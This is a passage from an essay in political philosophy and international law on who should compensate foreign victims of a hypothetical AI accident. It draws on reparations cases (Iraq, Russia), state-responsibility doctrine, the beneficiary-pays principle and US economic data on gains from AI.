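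### Iraq's payments for the invasion of Kuwait

Pasternak uses Iraq's compensation for the invasion of Kuwait to show the limits of her theory. Saddam Hussein's army invaded on August 2, 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out seven months later. In 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Compensation Commission to deal with the claims. People, companies, governments and other bodies submitted nearly 2.7 million, according to Al-Monitor (2022). The commission paid 52.4 billion dollars to more than 1.5 million claimants, as UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation* (2022) records. The last payment, about 629 million dollars, went to Kuwait in January 2022. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) calls the full settlement "an unprecedented achievement".

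The money came from a percentage of Iraq's oil exports (UN News, 2022). When Iraq began exporting again in late 1996, under a United Nations program that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine, the fund took 30 percent. The Security Council cut the share to 25 percent at the end of 2000. The 5 percent rate that Al-Monitor reports dates only from 2003, after the fall of Saddam Hussein. Iraq stopped paying in 2014, while fighting the Islamic State, and started again in 2018 at a lower rate.

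The total comes to roughly 2,900 dollars for each of the about 18 million people in Iraq in 1990. In the 1990s, when the country was under severe sanctions, the money came from the same oil sales that paid for food imports. Iraq finished paying 31 years after the invasion, when people born at the time of the invasion were well into adulthood.

Pasternak does not deny that most Iraqis took part in their state in 1990. They served in the army, went to political rallies or informed on dissidents. But their government subjected them to extraordinary repression and indoctrination, so most never had a chance to reflect on their citizenship and had every reason to see it as forced on them. They may have met the first condition, but there is no good reason to think they met the second. She concludes that schemes of this kind unjustly burden ordinary people, and that other countries should "pierce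 the veil of the state" and pursue those who share the blame.

Pasternak's conclusion is persuasive for the 1990s but less obviously right for the later payments. From 2005 Iraqis elected their parliaments, in imperfect but contested elections. On her view this makes no difference because, as Collins explains, participation makes citizens liable only if the state was democratic both when it did wrong and when it pays. But West Germany agreed in 1952 to compensate Israel for the crimes of a dictatorship, and few people think its taxpayers should have been exempt. Pasternak might hold them liable on another ground from her checklist, since many had supported the regime or gained from it. Alternatively, one could drop the requirement that the state was democratic when it did wrong, and ask only whether the people paying today take part willingly now. They inherit the state's buildings, oil fields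 and treaties, so it seems fair that they also inherit its debts.

Many of the claimants were migrant workers from Asia and the Arab world who had fled Kuwait and lost their jobs and belongings. They were as innocent as the Iraqis and often as poor, and the commission paid individuals like them first. The last claim it finished paying belonged to Kuwait's state oil company, which had won 14.7 billion dollars for damaged oil fields and lost sales. It is hard to see why Iraqis who had lived through a dictatorship, sanctions and two more wars should have gone on paying a state company in a much richer country. A fairer scheme might have compensated the individuals in full and canceled most of the other claims once the dictator was gone.

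### Russia's debt to Ukraine

Similar questions arise about Russia. In February 2025 the World Bank, the Ukrainian government and their partners estimated that recovery and reconstruction in Ukraine would cost 524 billion dollars over ten years, or about 3,600 dollars for each person in Russia. The Council of Europe had already opened a register where Ukrainians can record their losses. In December 2025 more than thirty states and the European Union signed a convention in The Hague to set up a commission that will decide the claims. The convention did not settle who would pay.

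The most obvious source of money for reparations is the Russian central bank's reserves, of which about 210 billion euros are frozen in the European Union. In December 2025 EU leaders considered using them to back a large loan to Ukraine. They could not agree, partly because Belgium, where most of the money is held, feared lawsuits and retaliation. They decided instead to borrow 90 billion euros on the markets and lend it to Ukraine, which has to repay the loan only if Russia pays reparations. Until then, taxpayers in the European Union back a debt that arose from Russia's war.

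І. Н. observes that Pasternak's conditions in effect mean that others may not legitimately ask today's Russia and Belarus for reparations, and doubts that most of the Eastern European intellectuals who argue about collective responsibility will like this answer. The review also reports an objection by Jeff King, who thinks a state's legal responsibility has to continue over time and can't depend on its citizens' state of mind. King asks whether undemocratic states may tax their citizens to repay loans if they may not tax them to pay reparations, and, if they may not, whether anyone should lend to them.

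If either a bank that lent to a dictator or the victims of his state must go unpaid, it should be the bank. A bank can refuse to lend to a dictator or charge him a higher rate, whereas the owner of a bombed apartment in Kharkiv never agreed to deal with Russia at all. It would therefore be hard on victims to make citizens repay loans but not compensate victims, even if the loans paid for something the public needs, such as a power station. There is also a long-standing argument that a people should not have to repay "odious" debts, which a despot ran up for his own purposes.

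Taking Russia's frozen reserves may partly avoid this problem. The reserves belong to the Russian state and came largely from exports that would otherwise have benefited the public, so ordinary Russians would still lose something. But Russia has been unable to use the money since 2022, so taking it would not immediately raise taxes or close hospitals, as a levy on current oil sales could. The burden on people who had no say in the war would be much lighter than the one Iraqis bore.

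### China's taxpayers

China has some of the world's leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one of them could cause the accident in the invented case. If the Chinese state owed the victims 40 billion dollars because it licensed the system carelessly, the cost would be less than 30 dollars for each of China's roughly 1.4 billion people. The small amount doesn't settle whether it would be fair to make them pay.

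Pasternak accepts that people in an undemocratic state can be genuinely intentional citizens if the state combines wide participation with little repression and plenty of information. China does not meet this test, because the Communist Party allows no organized opposition and censors remove criticism of its major decisions. A Chinese engineer who thought the regulator was ignoring a danger could raise it with her superiors, but could not start a newspaper about it or campaign to replace the government.

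Even if surveys found that most Chinese people are proud of their country, that would not settle whether they take part in the state willingly. Chinese schools teach citizenship, and Hsu, Teets and colleagues (2022), in *The Construction and Performance of Citizenship in Contemporary China*, used a 2018 national survey to test whether people more exposed to this teaching are more influenced by the state's conception of citizenship, which they describe as passive obedience and loyalty. When a state spends years teaching loyalty and punishes some kinds of dissent, outsiders can't easily tell a willing citizen from a well-trained or careful one. Collins would go further than Pasternak, and wonders whether outsiders should ever declare that people throughout an undemocratic state take part willingly.

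If liability depends on taking part in the state, then most Chinese taxpayers should not pay. Whether they should pay as a matter of fair play is less clear. Many have benefited enormously from what their state has built, and may also benefit from a growing AI industry, which could justify a modest contribution. But fair play also requires fair terms, and people who are not allowed to organize to change the rules can reasonably complain that the terms are unfair.

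If two companies, one in China and one in a democracy, caused identical accidents because their regulators were equally careless, Pasternak's theory would charge the democracy's taxpayers and exempt most of China's. This seems to penalize countries for being democratic. It could also reward repression, since a government that silences its critics could cite their silence as a reason its people should not pay.

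The first complaint is weaker than it looks. Citizens of a democracy owe more because they are free to learn what their state is doing and to try to stop it, while others are not. Hardly anyone would give up that freedom to avoid a 400 dollar bill. Greater liability does not penalize these citizens, just as being liable for debts does not penalize adults even though children are exempt.

The worry about rewarding repression is more serious, because the Chinese government would gain from the exemption even though it is the party at fault. If foreign courts and governments excused it from paying, it would have 40 billion dollars more to spend, including on its police. Its AI companies could also take risks abroad more cheaply than their competitors. The exemption should therefore protect taxpayers without canceling the state's debt. That is difficult, since a government that has to pay can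 raise taxes or cut pensions. Collins notes that these choices do not affect everyone equally. Spending cuts hurt people who rely on public services, and government borrowing can raise interest rates for people who need loans.

Other countries would have to choose assets whose loss the government could not easily pass on to ordinary citizens. They could start with the foreign property of the officials who ignored the danger. If 500 officials each had 20 million dollars abroad, seizing all of it would raise 10 billion, a quarter of the bill (these figures are invented too). But a court would have to establish that each official was to blame, and officials who expected this would keep their money at home. Other countries could also seize the state's own stakes in technology companies, which have paid it a return on the risks it allowed. A third possible source is a levy on the foreign sales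 of the country's other AI companies. If those sales came to 50 billion dollars a year, a 6 percent levy would raise the remaining 30 billion in ten years. The companies would pass some of the levy on to their customers abroad. There is at least some justification for this, because those customers had been buying from an underinsured industry.

Pasternak wants better ways of confiscating resources from the people who control repressive states. Collins asks why democracies should not use the same methods at home, given that charging people according to blame is the first item on Pasternak's checklist. The methods should be easier to use in a democracy, where more of the people to blame can be found and the courts are more independent. A democracy that pursued the minister who suppressed the report, and the investors who profited from his silence, would have less to charge its other citizens.

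## When harm by a private company becomes the state's debt

Iraq owed compensation for the invasion of Kuwait because its own army carried it out. An AI company acts for its shareholders, and under international law an accident it causes is not normally an act of the host state. The state can still owe the victims compensation, but usually only for what its own officials did or failed to do, and the amount may be much less than the damage.

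### Whose act was it?

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility specify whose acts count as the state's. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its legislature, courts, ministries and army, and of private bodies that exercise governmental authority under its laws, such as a company that runs a prison. It is responsible even when they exceed their powers. It is responsible for the acts of other private parties only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. A company that sells an AI system to banks normally falls outside these categories.

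Sykes and Posner (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, discuss two cases that show how narrow the categories are. In the 1920s a tribunal considered the case of a deputy constable in Texas who had a private quarrel with a Mexican consul and attacked him twice. He first assaulted the consul in the street, and later assaulted him on a streetcar, arrested him and took him to jail. The tribunal held the United States directly responsible only for the second attack, in which the constable had used his official powers.

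The United States funded and trained the Contras, a rebel group, to fight the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled that this support did not make the rebels' crimes acts of the United States, but it held the United States responsible for its own part, including arming and training them. By the same reasoning, even generous subsidies to an AI company would not make the company's accident an act of the host state. The accident could count as an act of the state if the army was using the system and officers were directing what it did.

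### The duty of due diligence

A state also has its own obligations regarding what private people do on its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Albania did not pay until the 1990s, after its communist government had fallen, so the money came from people who had had no say in the matter.

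Due diligence is the care a state must take to stop activities under its jurisdiction from harming other countries. The International Court of Justice described this duty in a July 2025 opinion on climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) records an argument by some participants that states are not responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. The court replied that a state can be responsible even if the companies' conduct is not attributed to it, because it has a duty to regulate private actors and is responsible for its own failure to do so.

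To meet the duty, a state must have and enforce laws and procedures for controlling the dangerous activity. It must also assess the risks of large projects and sometimes warn and consult other countries. The court expects more care when the harm is more likely or more serious, and more from rich states than from poor ones. A state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. But a state that took every measure within its power is not responsible just because the harm happened anyway.

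The advisory opinion is not binding, and it concerns environmental harm, which does not include an AI system corrupting bank records in other countries. The rule from the Albanian case is broader, but it covers only what a state knowingly allows. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts endorsed a similar rule for harm through computer networks, but only as a voluntary norm. It is therefore unsettled whether a host state breaks international law if it regulates AI carelessly, without knowing of a particular danger, and the damage abroad is purely financial.

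Even a clear breach does not make the state liable for all the damage. The United Nations court said that a state can be found responsible without proof of damage, but can be ordered to pay only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between its wrongful act and the loss. It had applied a strict version of this test in 2007, when it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it.

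Suppose a proper inspection would have limited the AI company's damage to 35 billion dollars instead of 60 billion. The company and its insurers could still have paid 20 billion, leaving 15 billion unpaid instead of 40 billion. The state's carelessness then accounts for 25 billion, or 250 dollars per taxpayer. If experts could say only that an inspection might have found the fault, the state might owe nothing. Victims usually cannot make such a claim themselves unless a treaty allows it, so their own government has to make it for them.

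A country that hosts the company's data centers may know little about what runs in them. The drafters of the international rules faced this problem after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in India. Pemmaraju (2023) recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that one draft made a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about a dangerous activity. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, and many developing countries objected.

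The country where the company has its headquarters may be better informed. *In Search of Alternative Solutions* argues that an investor's home country can be responsible for failing to deter or punish human rights abuses the investor commits abroad. Tzevelekos presents this as what the law ought to be. Such a rule would prevent a rich country from keeping an AI company's profits and taxes while leaving a poorer one responsible for the company's data centers.

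### The state as an employer

Sykes and Posner offer an economic explanation of why states are usually responsible for the acts of their officials but not of private citizens. They compare the state to an employer. If delivery drivers could pay for every accident they caused, and victims could easily sue them, it would matter little whether their employer was liable too. But drivers often have little money. Making the employer pay gives it a reason to train and supervise them, and adds the cost of accidents to the price of deliveries.

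By this reasoning, a state should pay for harm that people under its authority do to foreigners only if two conditions hold. The victims must be unable to get adequate compensation from the people who harmed them, and the state must be able to monitor those people at reasonable cost. Harm by officials usually meets both conditions, because officials have limited assets and often enjoy immunity, and the state chooses, trains and can dismiss them. The state has much less control over ordinary citizens, so when they do the harm, its main duty is to give foreigners access to working courts where they can sue.

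Sykes and Posner acknowledge that the comparison between a government and a business has limits. They call it "an optimistic conjecture" that officials will try to keep the cost of liability down as a business would. A government does not aim at profit, and voters rarely choose one for its record on international law. But paying foreigners leaves a government less to spend on its voters, so officials should prefer to avoid the expense. Sykes and Posner doubt that liability would also lead governments to choose the right scale of activity, so their case rests mainly on better monitoring.

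The condition about compensation excludes some AI developers. BP estimated in 2018 that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had cost it about $65 billion, and it stayed in business. The largest technology companies could probably survive a similar bill. A younger developer with large debts could not, and its shareholders would not normally have to pay more than they had invested. Foreign victims would also need a court willing to hear their case and assets the court could seize. In the invented case, the condition clearly holds.

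A state's monitoring of a company is harder to judge. Sykes and Posner note that a homeowner who hires a plumber is not normally liable if the plumber floods the house next door. They think this is sensible because most homeowners don't know what a careful plumber would do. Officials are in a similar position when the people who best understand a new AI system all work for the company that built it. Tests may also miss faults that appear only in use. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), anyone can copy them, and the state can no longer recall the system.

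A state can hire experts to check on a company, which few homeowners would do to check on a plumber. The United Kingdom has had a public institute for testing advanced AI models since 2023. A state can also demand a company's test results, inspect its data centers and forbid it to release a system. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does 60 billion dollars of damage. The expected loss is then 600 million dollars a year. Inspections that cost 200 million a year and halved the chance would save 300 million, so they would be worth the money. If they reduced the chance by only a tenth, they would save 60 million and would not be worth the money on these grounds.

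So the second condition probably holds for some checks on AI developers and not for others, and the state should answer for the checks it could reasonably have made. Sykes and Posner consider a similar rule for employers whose staff sexually harass their colleagues. The best rule may be to make an employer liable only if it failed to adopt and enforce a policy against harassment, which is close to a due diligence standard. Its drawback is that somebody has to find out what the employer or the ministry did, and foreign victims are badly placed to do so.

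This economic account gives a government a reason to accept part of the company's debt, but not a reason to collect the money from one taxpayer rather than another. It does offer taxpayers some protection, because Sykes and Posner want a state's liability to match the harm, with nothing added as punishment. They argue that excessive penalties lead to wasteful precautions and discourage useful activities.

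### From the right to life to people abroad

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this on the precautionary principle, under which governments may not delay action because of scientific uncertainty when the harm could be irreversible. The principle comes mostly from environmental law, but they consider it a general principle of international law that also applies to AI.

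They then turn to the human right to life, which directly binds states but not private companies. States must not kill people arbitrarily and must also protect them from threats that other people create, so a state has to regulate its AI companies. The danger does not have to be immediate. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main human rights treaties, requires states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. In a case that islanders brought against Australia, it considered the danger from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away, although it found no violation of the right to life.

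Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to extend state responsibility to harm abroad. The court, which was discussing environmental damage, said a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if activities within its territory cause the damage. Druzin and colleagues say the principle "clearly" covers any threat to life that originates in a state's territory, including AI.

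This step in the argument is weaker than they suggest. The United States, home to many leading AI companies, has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions, because the six were not under those countries' jurisdiction. In 2025 the International Court of Justice left open the question of when a state's human rights obligations extend beyond its borders. The case for a duty to protect a country's own residents from AI is therefore much stronger than the case for a duty to protect foreigners.

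The argument would also cover only part of the damage in the invented case. If the system shut down hospitals as well as banks and 1,000 patients died, their families could appeal to the right to life. Druzin and colleagues note that a state must provide redress when it violates that right. Account holders who lost their savings would need another basis for a claim.

### A careless state

Suppose the regulator asked for 200 inspectors, parliament paid for 20 without giving a reason, and those 20 missed a fault that a normal inspection would have found. If the duty of due diligence applies, the state owes the victims the 25 billion dollars that its carelessness cost them. Taxpayers can complain that parliament was careless and they were not, and some will have campaigned for more inspectors.

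Most accounts of citizen liability still apply to some extent, because the state itself did wrong. Pasternak could charge willing citizens for a failure visible in a public budget, although she would first seek payment from those most to blame and those who gained. Huseby's argument from incentives is strongest in this case. Miller's cooperative practice model also fits fairly well. If the missing inspectors saved each taxpayer two dollars a year, everyone shared the saving, including those who opposed it, though 250 dollars is a lot to pay for so small a benefit.

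Stilz's theory gives only weak support for charging citizens, because parliament offered no reason that could count as a judgment about their rights. Miller's like-minded model applies only if the public was hostile to inspections and parliament was acting on that hostility. An individualist would charge only the legislators and officials who were at fault, which would leave most of the 25 billion unpaid.

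The other 15 billion of the residual bill would have remained even with enough inspectors, so it needs the same justification as a bill from a state that took proper care.

### A state that subsidizes the industry

Now suppose the state inspected the company properly but also paid a quarter of the cost of its data centers. In its climate opinion, the court mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licenses among the ways a state may fail to protect the climate. Such support is wrongful only when it breaches a duty to prevent harm. A state that supervises an industry well may therefore owe foreigners nothing extra for also subsidizing it.

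The subsidy matters more morally. Subsidizing an industry is more like buying Lee's drinks than taking him to a bar, as Steinhoff's Sunday club did. The taxpayers' money helped build the system that did the damage, so their position is closer to that of the workers in Miller's river firm. If taxpayers put up a quarter of the money, they arguably owe a quarter of the residual bill, or 100 dollars each.

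Taxpayers can reasonably reply that the government made them finance the company, gave them no shares or votes in return, and now wants them to pay for its accident as well. Even shareholders, who get the profits, don't normally have to pay a company's debts with their own money. Miller's model therefore applies only to the extent that the subsidy brought taxpayers real benefits, such as jobs or cheaper services.

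The subsidy alone may not make the other accounts apply. Taxpayers clearly took part in it, as Pasternak requires, but her theory concerns what citizens owe for their state's wrongs, and a well-supervised subsidy may not be a wrong. Stilz's theory has the same difficulty, and it is also unclear whether a state interprets anyone's rights when it pays a company to build data centers. Both theories apply again if ministers relaxed the inspections to protect their investment. The like-minded model applies only if the subsidy expressed a public enthusiasm that encouraged the company to take the risk.

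### A state that took every reasonable care

If the state inspected the company thoroughly, gave it no subsidy, and could not have discovered the problem, it owes nothing under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. The United Nations court expressly did not address the rules on harm from acts that international law does not prohibit. A few treaties, such as the one on damage by space objects, go further, but no general rule makes a state pay for private accidents regardless of fault.

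In 1978 the International Law Commission began separate work on harm from lawful activities, and its rapporteur Julio Barbosa at first wanted states to be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. As Pemmaraju explains, opponents objected that the activities were lawful. In the 1990s Barbosa instead proposed making the operator strictly liable and the state liable only for a lack of due diligence. Under that division, the victims bear the rest of the loss when the operator runs out of money.

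Taxpayers have their strongest complaint in this case, because neither they nor their government did anything wrong. Stilz's and Pasternak's theories don't apply, since the state has no debt for citizens to share. Huseby's argument also gives little reason to single out these taxpayers, because their state was already careful. The like-minded model would apply only if the public had encouraged a risk that nobody noticed.

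Only Miller's cooperative practice model might still apply, because outcome responsibility does not require fault and the citizens let a dangerous industry operate. A reasonable person might have foreseen AI accidents in general, even if nobody could have found this particular defect. But the model also requires that the taxpayers benefited from the industry and had a fair chance to influence the terms on which it operated.

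## Whether citizens gain from AI companies and can influence them

The workers in Miller's river firm benefited from the polluting process and voted on it, so under his cooperative practice model even those who lost the vote could owe a share of the costs. Whether taxpayers benefit from AI companies and can influence them depends on the country. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so it is the obvious country to examine.

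Several philosophers think that someone who benefits from a wrong can owe something to its victims, even without having had any influence over it. If these philosophers are right, some taxpayers could owe something even where Miller's model does not apply.

### Owing because one gained

The political theorist Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four farmers who each own a quarter of an island and need 200 kilos of an edible root a year to survive. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others work five hours a day and grow just enough. One of these three secretly tries to divert the underground river toward her own land but bungles it, and the water from her fields and one neighbor's ends up under another neighbor's fields. At harvest the lucky neighbor has 400 kilos. The unlucky neighbor and the culprit have nothing, and the culprit kills herself.

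The unlucky farmer will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos. The hard worker could spare them most easily, but Butt thinks the lucky neighbor has a special reason to provide them, because her extra 200 kilos grew with the water the victim lost. Under what is usually called the beneficiary pays principle, people who gain from a wrong, even involuntarily, can owe its victims some or all of the gain. The wrongdoer should normally compensate the victims first, and beneficiaries never have to give up so much that they end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened.

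In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry consider a man of 50 who learns from his father's papers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. The next candidate on the waiting list became a car mechanic, spent time in jail and had an unhappy life. The son did nothing wrong and cannot give back his education, but Goodin and Barry think he should give up the cash value of what he gained from it. That amount may be small even if the other man's life went very badly.

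They suggest that the general public could cover the rest of the victim's loss. This would cost each person very little, and people who didn't know whether they would ever be victims might sensibly agree to it. The scheme works well when the public and the possible victims are the same people. With AI, taxpayers in the host state would be insuring foreigners who don't insure them, unless other countries adopted the same rule.

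It is less clear why gaining should create an obligation at all. Butt answers that people who condemn a wrong but refuse to give up what they gained from it undermine their own condemnation. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the same could be said of victims who decline compensation. That seems absurd, since a victim can turn down money and still think the person who hurt her did wrong.

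*Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (Duus-Otterstrom, 2024) gives a different reason. Duus-Otterstrom imagines that Andrew wants to impress Clare, who owns a café. He spreads a false rumor that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave's café does equally well because lightning has made a tree outside it unusually beautiful. Clare seems to have a reason to help Betty that Dave does not. Duus-Otterstrom explains this by arguing that immoral plans should not succeed, and that Andrew's plan succeeds as long as Clare keeps the extra income.

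On this explanation, an AI company's shareholders are more like Clare than taxpayers are, because a company that skips safety tests usually does so to increase its profits. Taxpayers would be in Clare's position if their government had let the company skip the tests in order to bring them jobs or cheaper services.

Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, argues for rejecting the beneficiary pays principle altogether. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, discusses another objection, that the principle favors some victims arbitrarily. Suppose an AI system wipes out the savings of two families, but only one family's loss enriches somebody. Only that family can then seek compensation from a beneficiary, though the other is just as poor. This is a good reason not to rely on the principle alone to compensate people, but a weaker reason to let the beneficiary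 keep the money.

### Benefits that are unwanted, unavoidable or already spent

A man orders a new driveway, but an enemy swaps the instructions and the builders pave his neighbor's driveway instead. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider used this example to argue that the neighbor owes nothing for a benefit he never asked for. Butt replies that it shows only that the neighbor need not pay the full price. If the work cost £500 but was worth £200 to the neighbor, he can pay £200 and be no worse off than before. If he preferred the old driveway, he owes nothing.

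By this standard, a taxpayer who dislikes chatbots and never uses one has gained nothing from them directly. But only the neighbor knows what the new driveway is worth to him, and he has a reason to say he preferred the old one if he would be billed for the new one. Butt therefore doubts that the law could enforce such debts against individuals. He thinks it is easier to tell whether a large group has gained, for instance by becoming more prosperous overall. But a rise in average income doesn't show that a particular taxpayer is better off.

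A taxpayer may also protest that she could not have refused the benefit. David Hume made a similar complaint when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and charged him. If he had to pay, Hume argued, tradesmen could go around Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and billing the owners. Butt agrees in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* that the law should not let people do business this way, but argues that a contractor who does unrequested work has chosen to risk his money, unlike the victim of a wrong.

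In Butt's own example, a woman pays £1,000 to have her hedge cut into the shape of a peacock, but an enemy's trick sends the gardener to the house next door, and he cuts the hedge there instead. The man who lives there had written a letter ordering the same thing but forgot to mail it. He comes home and is delighted. When he hears a knock, he expects the gardener and answers the door with £1,000 in an envelope, but it is the woman, who explains what happened and asks for the money. Butt thinks he should give it to her, but reports that audiences disagree about the case.

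Couto adds that people can choose whether to keep such a benefit even if they did not choose to receive it. A taxpayer cannot return economic growth, but she can pay money of the same value. Still, it seems harsh to treat the campaigner against the AI company like someone who welcomed its profits. Unterreiner suggests in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* that the duty to give up a benefit may vary with a person's intent in acquiring and using it. On this view, if the campaigner's pension fund bought shares in the company without asking her, she might owe less than an investor who chose them for their returns.

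Benefits that people have already spent are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank pays 2,000 dollars into a woman's account by mistake. She thinks the money is hers and spends 1,500 dollars on a vacation she would not otherwise have taken. In some countries the law would make her return only the remaining 500 dollars, because repaying everything would leave her worse off than if the mistake had never happened. Taxpayers could likewise say that they spent their gains from AI years before the accident.

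Goodin and Barry accept that such disruption can reduce what a beneficiary owes, but they treat it as an excuse that must outweigh a standing duty to pay. The excuse is stronger for some taxpayers than others. Someone who used a tax cut to pay off her mortgage still has the gain, a house with no debt on it. The excuse also depends on good faith, so it would not help people who spent the money after learning victims had a claim to it.

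### Gains from a lawful but risky activity

Supporters of the principle mostly limit it to gains from wrongs or injustice. Goodin and Barry would press it much less insistently if a clerical error, rather than a bribe, had got the son into Harvard. They point out that many countries have public funds for crime victims, while New Zealand is the only one they know of with a general scheme for accidents. Page (2024), in *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, borrows the example of a man whose apartment stays warm because the tenant downstairs heats hers. He gains at her expense, but he has not been unjustly enriched.

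Butt thinks people may also have moral reasons to give up gains that came from someone else's bad luck or from blameless mistakes, but says this would need a different justification. Frigault (2024) bases one on fair play in *Fair Play Externalism and the Obligation to Relinquish*. In an Australian experiment, volunteers boarded buses with empty fare cards and asked for a free ride. Drivers let 72 percent of the white volunteers stay on, but only 36 percent of the Black ones. Frigault argues that people can have a duty to give up group advantages of this kind even if nobody did wrong or was harmed.

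The argument is hard to apply to an AI accident abroad because it concerns people who take part in the same political system, which gives one group an advantage over another. The victims of an accident abroad live under other governments. The argument might apply better to inequalities within the host state, for example if one region got most of the industry's jobs while another lived with the noise and the power lines.

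But a lawful activity can still be wrong. Suppose a company releases a system without running a test that any careful developer would run, which the host state's law allows, and the system damages foreign banks. The company has broken no law at home, but the banks' customers could reasonably say that it wronged them. The principle would then cover what people gained because the company skipped the test.

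A taxpayer's gain from the wrong may be small. Suppose the AI industry is worth 300 dollars a year to an average taxpayer, and would have been worth 290 if the company had spent three more months on testing. She gained 10 dollars from the wrong. Butt's principle covers only gains that the wrong itself produced, so she owes at most 10 dollars, even if the bill is 400. The other 290 dollars came from activity that wronged nobody.

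The full 300 dollars would count under Miller's model, because the test is whether a member benefits from the practice, not from a particular wrong. The difference matters most when the company and the host state have both taken all reasonable care, because the beneficiary pays principle then gives no reason to charge taxpayers.

### Who gains in the United States

AI has probably made Americans richer on average. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that, without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other businesses grow, perhaps replacing about half of the lost growth. Much of the equipment was also imported, including advanced chips from Taiwan.

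The gains from rising share prices are very unequal. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 62 percent of American adults said they owned shares, including through retirement accounts. But according to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own about 1 percent. If AI raised the value of these shares by an average of 1,000 dollars per household, the average gain would be almost 9,000 dollars in the richest tenth and about 20 dollars in the poorer half.

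Wages might spread the gains more widely, but workers have been getting a smaller share of what businesses produce. In the third quarter of 2025, their share in the nonfarm business sector was 53.8 percent, the lowest since official records began in 1947. The share has been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot be the main reason. Even so, people who live on their wages now gain less from each dollar of growth than their parents did.

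AI may have left some young workers worse off. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a first estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Two months later, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. The findings are compatible, since losses in one age group and a few occupations barely affect the national figures.

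People also gain by using AI. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was 98 dollars. For the 82 million American adults who used it, that comes to about 97 billion dollars in 2024, or nearly 1,200 dollars each. This is close to the measure that Butt, Goodin and Barry recommend, because it counts what the product is worth to its user. By this measure, the average user gained about three times the 400-dollar bill in one year. But most adults were not users, and the estimate covers every company's products, including those of careful companies.

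Taxpayers who neither use AI nor own shares can still gain if the industry pays taxes that fund their schools and hospitals, but they may also pay more for electricity. PJM, a grid operator that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor estimated that data centers had added 9.3 billion dollars to these payments for the year beginning in June 2025. That is about 140 dollars per person, though businesses bear some of it. A retired renter in Ohio who owns no shares and doesn't use AI could easily be worse off because of the industry.

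Many of the people who gain are not American. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, more than twice the US population, so most of them must live elsewhere. The Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and Singapore's state investment fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. If benefiting were reason enough to make people pay, SoftBank's shareholders should pay before the renter in Ohio. Some victims will have gained too, such as a bank that saved money for years by using the system that later corrupted its records.

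Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, thinks it is nearly impossible to work out how much each person gains from a system as complex as the world economy. The same is probably true of AI. Miller's model needs less precision, because it depends only on whether a member benefits. But the amount still matters somewhat, since a $5 gain would do little to justify a $400 bill.

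### Having a say and getting one's way

Someone can have a fair chance to influence a decision and still lose. If the campaigner for compulsory insurance could find out what was at stake, make her case in public and cast a vote that counted as much as anyone else's, losing by 55 percent to 45 doesn't show that the process was unfair. A person can also get what she wants without having any influence, as when a dictator happens to agree with her.

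In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. In Pew Research Center surveys, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a general AI safety law.

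Voters may have influence even when the law differs from what they tell pollsters they want. A person may say she wants strict rules on AI but vote on prices or immigration because she cares more about them, and politicians who follow her priorities are still responding to her. The gap between opinion and law is better evidence of unfairness if it persists when voters do treat AI as important, or if something keeps the subject off the ballot. Pew also found that nearly six in ten Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives. This finding is more directly about influence, but someone who feels powerless over her employer's software may still have some influence over the law.

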